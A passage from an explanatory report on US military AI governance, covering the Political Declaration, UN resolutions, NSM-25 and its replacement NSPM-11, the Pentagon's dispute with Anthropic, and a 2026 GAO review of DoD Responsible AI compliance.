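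- **Accountability**, led by Canada and Portugal, covers appropriate care, documentation and training (E to G).
- **Oversight**, led by Austria, covers legal reviews, senior officials and bias (B to D).

The United States helped lead the most technical work, where Mortelmans said it had a "comparative advantage". The delegates planned to reconvene in 2025 but had not yet chosen a location. State Department officials hoped for yearly plenaries hosted by different countries, with workshops and wargames in between.

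### Have other states changed their policies?

The best evidence of the Declaration's influence would be a national policy that cites it or a review process that a government created to comply with it. Endorsing states promised to release "appropriate information" about their implementation, which could provide such evidence, but each state decides what is appropriate.

Britain and Australia both issued new rules after endorsing the Declaration, but this timing is weaker evidence of its influence. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes both sets of rules. Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, from November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight". Australia's defense AI policy of March 2026 requires lawful use, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls.

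The Australian and British cases do not establish that the Declaration changed either country's policy. Australia's requirements resemble measures A and B, but Australia already had to review the legality of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which is decades older than the Declaration. The Cove compares Australia's position with the Directive, the British rules and NATO's principles, but not with the Declaration. Britain, as a NATO member, had accepted the alliance's principles two years before it endorsed the Declaration.

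A State Department official told Breaking Defense that, to attend the plenary, governments had to work out whom to send and which of their agencies should take part. That may be a useful start for a country with little military AI, although it is far from a working system of legal reviews and tests.

### US diplomacy since January 2025

The Trump administration still praises US policies on military AI but rejects UN efforts to govern the technology. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (October 27, 2025) claims that the country sets the "global gold standard" for responsible military use of AI and calls international control of AI "counterproductive".

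Ten days later, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about military AI and international security. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States opposed it after backing a similar resolution in 2024. The United States' *Explanation of vote* argues that the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralized control over AI and American troops. It cites DoD's autonomous weapons policy and ethical principles as proof of US leadership, and welcomes talks with other countries outside the UN framework.

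Neither statement mentions the Declaration, though it is an obvious example of such talks because the United States created it and it operates outside the UN. Neither announces that the United States has withdrawn its support or gives any sign of a second plenary.

According to the United Nations, the full Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with the United States again opposed. The resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN meeting on military AI as a whole (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

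The Assembly also voted 118 to 9 to demand human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The United States voted against this too, although its February 2023 text had contained a similar commitment. Its vote does not necessarily mean it has abandoned human control. Britain and France also voted no, and the resolution itself notes their policy of keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

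In February 2026 the United States also declined to sign a declaration at the third summit on military AI, in A Coruña, Spain. The non-binding text had 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. Much of this overlaps with the Political Declaration. The United States had supported the less detailed statements from the earlier summits in The Hague and Seoul.

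Like the United States, China did not sign the summit's joint declaration, and only 35 of the 85 countries present did, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant, and an adviser to the summit said some disliked endorsing more concrete policies. Neither explanation came from the US government. The signatories included Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands and Ukraine (Waldersee, 2026). All six had also endorsed the Political Declaration, so some of its main supporters are now developing shared principles without the United States.

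### Does the Declaration undermine a treaty?

The main criticism is that the Declaration diverts effort from a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023) ranks it among the weakest proposals any state had made in the UN discussions. The Declaration does not ban weapons that lack meaningful human control or weapons that target people. The group calls this a step backwards because the United States and five allies had already proposed at the UN that states prohibit some autonomous weapons.

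The group also objected to the timing. The United States launched the Declaration a week before a conference in Costa Rica, where Latin American and Caribbean governments were preparing to call for a treaty. The launch also coincided with the Hague summit's closing statement, and the European Leadership Network thinks it probably surprised the organizers.

A State Department official told Breaking Defense that the United States was not trying to bypass or undermine the UN talks. The official said the talks were useful, but that disagreements there should not stop countries from "making progress where we can". For instance, two armed forces can share methods for testing an AI system without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is. The official also pointed out that the Declaration covers far more than weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not govern an AI system that sorts intelligence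 reports or schedules aircraft repairs, so the Declaration does not compete with such a treaty for these uses.

The evidence that the Declaration drew states away from a treaty on autonomous weapons is weak. The UN talks had stalled before the Declaration's launch in February 2023, and the United States had long opposed binding rules. Three months after the launch, the United States joined six other countries in proposing draft articles at the UN that covered prohibited weapons. Governments could evidently support both the Declaration and a treaty, since Austria had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument in 2018 and later agreed to lead the Declaration's oversight group.

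The critics have a stronger case about the Declaration's content. A government that endorses it can build a weapon that selects people as targets and still claim to be acting responsibly, as long as it tests the weapon, trains the crew and reviews the weapon's legality. The US argument for starting with shared practices also depends on governments continuing to share them, and in its 2025 statements the US government showed little interest in leading that work.

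Meanwhile, UN talks in November 2026 ended with a commitment to develop regulations for autonomous weapons by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether the regulations would be legally binding.

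## What did the October 2024 memorandum add, and what has replaced it?

NSM-25 and its companion Framework set common rules for AI in US military and intelligence agencies, and the Framework required the military to follow the Declaration. President Trump rescinded both in June 2026. His replacement, NSPM-11, still holds commanders and agency heads accountable for AI, but it drops most of the specific limits and does not mention the Declaration. It also gave DoD until about September 3, 2026, to update the Directive. A search of news coverage through December 2 found no updated text.

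### What the Framework required

On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Much of it concerns the US lead in AI, with orders to recruit foreign experts, build computing facilities and protect AI companies from foreign spies. Section 4.2 called for separate rules on how national security agencies use AI. Those rules are the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework covered AI in "national security systems", a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, military command and weapons.

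The Framework prohibited nine uses outright or under certain conditions. Agencies could not use AI to:

- profile or track people solely because they exercised their legal rights, such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex or religion;
- infer a person's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason;
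- infer traits such as religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make final decisions on a person's immigration status;
- issue intelligence analysis based solely on AI without warning its readers;
- remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

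The nuclear prohibition restored, for the United States alone, a commitment that negotiators had cut from the Declaration in November 2023.

The Framework ranked "high-impact" uses below the prohibited ones. In these uses, AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights or safety. The Framework presumed that some activities were high-impact, such as tracking people in real time for military action using only biometrics, or labeling someone a suspected terrorist. It left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to the Directive "and successor or related policies".

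An intelligence agency that wanted to use a model to flag suspected terrorists, for example, first had to write down the model's purpose, benefits and risks, and abandon the idea if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks. It had to check the data, test the model in realistic conditions and look for harmful bias, including differences in accuracy between demographic groups where relevant. Someone outside the development team had to evaluate the model "to the extent practicable". The agency also had to train its analysts, guard against overreliance on the model, and establish who was accountable for decisions. Once the model was in use, it had to monitor the model and include it in a yearly inventory for the president's national security adviser.

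An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to explain in writing why following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, obstruct critical operations, or gravely damage national security. The officer then had three days to tell the national security adviser. DoD and the intelligence community had to publish the number of waivers each year. These limits were tighter than those on the Directive's waiver. The nine prohibitions had no waiver procedure.

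Each agency also needed an AI governance board and officials to oversee privacy, civil liberties and safety. The chief AI officer's duties, which included removing barriers to AI, enforcing the Framework and granting waivers, could conflict. The officer or a designee also chaired the board. The oversight officials were a partial check because they reported directly to the agency head or the principal deputy.

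The Framework added protections for people affected by software that helps decide promotions. An agency had to tell them, where the law allowed, when AI had informed a decision against them, and give them a way to appeal to a human where practicable. The Declaration also covers this software but does not require notice or appeal.

### Did this make the Declaration US policy?

The Framework ordered that military uses of AI "shall adhere to the principles and measures" of the Declaration. This turned a political promise into an instruction to US agencies. It probably changed little in DoD's daily work, since most of the measures came from DoD's own policies, but DoD could no longer drop them just by rewriting those policies.

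NSM-25 covered all the intelligence agencies, including the CIA, which DoD policies do not bind. The order to follow the Declaration applied only in "military contexts", so it may have covered the CIA only when the agency supported military operations. However, the CIA did have to follow the Framework's practices for high-impact AI, which closely resembled the Declaration's measures.

| Declaration measure | Closest requirement in the Framework |
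|---|---|
| B. Legal compliance | No use of AI that violates domestic or international law |
| C. Senior oversight | A process for senior leaders to approve uses that pose significant risks |
| D. Unintended bias | Find and reduce causes of unlawful discrimination or harmful bias |
| E. Appropriate care | Appropriate human oversight, with clear accountability |
| F. Methods that personnel can understand and audit | Document the origin and quality of data; develop audit standards |
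| G. Users understand a system's limits | Train and assess operators, and reduce overreliance on AI |
| H. Well-defined uses | State the intended purpose in a risk assessment |
| I. Testing across the life cycle | Realistic tests before use and regular monitoring afterward |
| J. Safeguards against failures | Document possible failures and reduce risks that monitoring reveals |

The Framework therefore applied most of the Declaration's content to the intelligence agencies through its own rules. These were often more specific than the Declaration's, such as the rule on independent evaluation, but the Framework did not mention the ability to switch a system off, which is part of measure J.

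NSM-25 also kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which negotiators had removed from the Declaration. The phrase appeared in its list of risks, which included operators who understand AI too poorly to exercise such judgment.

NSM-25 gave the State Department 120 days to produce a strategy for promoting the Declaration's measures abroad. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) on NSM-25, 56 states had endorsed the Declaration, two more than in March 2024. The strategy was due in February 2025, a month after Biden left office, and the Framework's practices for high-impact AI took effect in April 2025, so the Trump administration was responsible for most of the work on both.

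### Hegseth's AI strategy and Anthropic

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits federal agencies for Congress, summarizes in *Artificial Intelligence*. The strategy called for an "AI first" fighting force. It treated Responsible AI partly as a rule for buying software, under which DoD should use models without vendor restrictions that "may limit lawful military applications" and should make a model's objectivity a primary criterion. It also required DoD to include "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts.

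Hegseth apparently left the AI Ethical Principles and the 2022 Responsible AI strategy in place, since GAO still describes Responsible AI as DoD's way of implementing the principles. But his addition shifted the emphasis from how DoD should design, test and supervise AI, the main subject of the 2022 strategy, to what vendors may forbid.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its bans on military use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. Its ban on fully autonomous weapons was stricter than US policy, because the Directive allows DoD to approve such weapons after senior review. A vendor that accepts "any lawful use" has to rely on the law and DoD policies for such limits, and DoD can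 change its policies.

### NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. It has four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** Agencies should remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** They should draw on commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, and customize it or build their own where necessary.
- **Assurance:** AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must undergo rigorous testing. No company may be able to disable or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's approval.
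- **Accountability:** Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting these obligations.

The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The dispute with Anthropic was probably one reason for the provision.

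NSPM-11's rescission of NSM-25 "and associated guidance" apparently covers the Framework, which existed only to carry out NSM-25.

| Subject | NSM-25 and the Framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine, most of them specific | Three broad ones, under "Accountability" |
| High-impact AI | Minimum practices before and during use | No such category |
| Nuclear weapons | A human stays "in the loop" | No mention |
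| Waivers | An agency may skip a risk practice | An agency may keep a contractor that breaks the policies |
| The Directive | Governs AI in weapons | DoD must update it and review it yearly |
| The Declaration | Military uses of AI must follow it | No mention |

The two memoranda are closer on human accountability. According to Fudan University, Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 Directive, saw significant continuity with Biden's policy in how NSPM-11 assigns responsibility. Both memoranda place responsibility in the chain of command, which NSPM-11 defines as a succession of "individuals". NSPM-11 also defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which resembles DoD's "governable" principle. But NSPM-11 has no standard for human judgment over the use of force, so the Directive remains the main source of such a standard.

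Some of the gaps may not be permanent. NSPM-11 gave the White House budget office and a committee on national security systems 90 days to write a new governance policy for AI in those systems. Where appropriate, the policy should match the rules for civilian agencies, which have their own minimum practices for high-impact AI. The defense secretary and intelligence officials also had 120 days to propose standard test methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risks. These documents could restore some of the Framework's safeguards. A classified annex may contain other rules, as NSM-25's may have.

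### The White House's reasons and its critics

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 calls NSM-25 outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and for making agencies dangerously dependent on single vendors. The complaint about ideology has some basis if the administration regards diversity policies as ideological, because the Framework told chief AI officers to promote "equity and inclusion" in AI governance. The complaint about vendors is hard to reconcile with NSM-25, which ordered officials to make it easier for new companies to compete and to give the government access to "a wide range of AI systems". Agencies may have become dependent on single vendors despite those orders.

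In NSPM-11, the White House also complains of "undue bureaucracy", which is its best argument. The Framework required boards, risk assessments, inventories and repeated reviews, and an agency could easily spend months on them before using a helpful tool. But some of that work, such as testing a model on realistic data, would be necessary even without a rule.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The text of NSPM-11 partly supports this objection. Its ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance adds little to existing law, while the Framework's limits on inferring emotions or religion could rule out uses that were otherwise legal. But several of the Framework's prohibitions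 also applied only to "unlawful" conduct. The bigger loss is probably that an agency no longer has to follow the Framework's steps for deciding whether a risky use is worthwhile, or report that use in its inventory.

### The missing update to the Directive

NSPM-11 gave DoD few instructions for the new Directive. The update must take account of rapid progress in AI, respect "the chain of command and operational authorities", and fit the four pillars. DoD could comply and still keep senior review and the standard of appropriate human judgment. It could also treat senior review as one of the "unnecessary barriers" that agencies must remove under the adoption pillar. Crowell & Moring warned that the order could "herald a major change" in policy on autonomous weapons.

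The search found no new text, but DoD could have met its deadline by issuing an update without publicizing it. Congress should know either way, because DoD must tell lawmakers about any change. The 2023 version remains the latest public text for comparison.

Meanwhile, DoD is reorganizing its forces around autonomous weapons. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on December 2 that DoD wants the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The article does not mention the Directive, but any armed drones the command buys could need senior review under the 2023 text if they choose their own targets.

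### Do DoD programs follow the department's guidelines?

GAO examined this in an October 14, 2026 report requested by a Senate committee. It surveyed ten DoD components about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI (software that can carry out tasks with some independence). The survey ran from June to August 2025, and GAO's project summaries reflected information through March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO used the six tenets of Responsible AI as its standard, so the survey did not test compliance with the Directive.

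All ten components had taken at least one step toward the governance tenet, and nine had created or begun creating oversight bodies. But four respondents said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. This may be the most serious result, because engineers build and test a system against its requirements and may never check a principle the requirements omit. Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

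NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) notes that six respondents had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Finding risks is part of the job, so this is not necessarily a bad sign. The four who had found none may have had safer projects, or may not have looked hard enough. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage. Czyz also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and do not have the force of a DoD instruction.

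GAO cautioned that ten projects cannot represent the whole department. DoD had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher.

GAO's findings about DoD's central AI office do not depend on the sample. The office's Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. EconoTimes reports that 29 of the 2022 strategy's 64 lines of effort were unfinished in April 2026. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across DoD did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work on the strategy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). DoD officials blamed other priorities, such as a toolkit for generative AI.

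In August 2025 DoD also moved its AI office down a level. The office's chief had reported to the deputy secretary of defense and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering.

Some of these problems began before the current policies. The council stopped meeting while Biden was still president. GAO completed its survey before Hegseth's January strategy and NSPM-11, so the survey cannot show whether either policy affected compliance.

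GAO recommended that the AI office define the council's responsibilities and how often it should meet, and address the staff shortage. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. DoD agreed with both recommendations to the AI office but had implemented neither by October 22, 2026, a GAO representative told NPR. DoD may be reluctant to implement them because they would mean more staff and a more active committee. In a January speech, Hegseth called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable and said that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".
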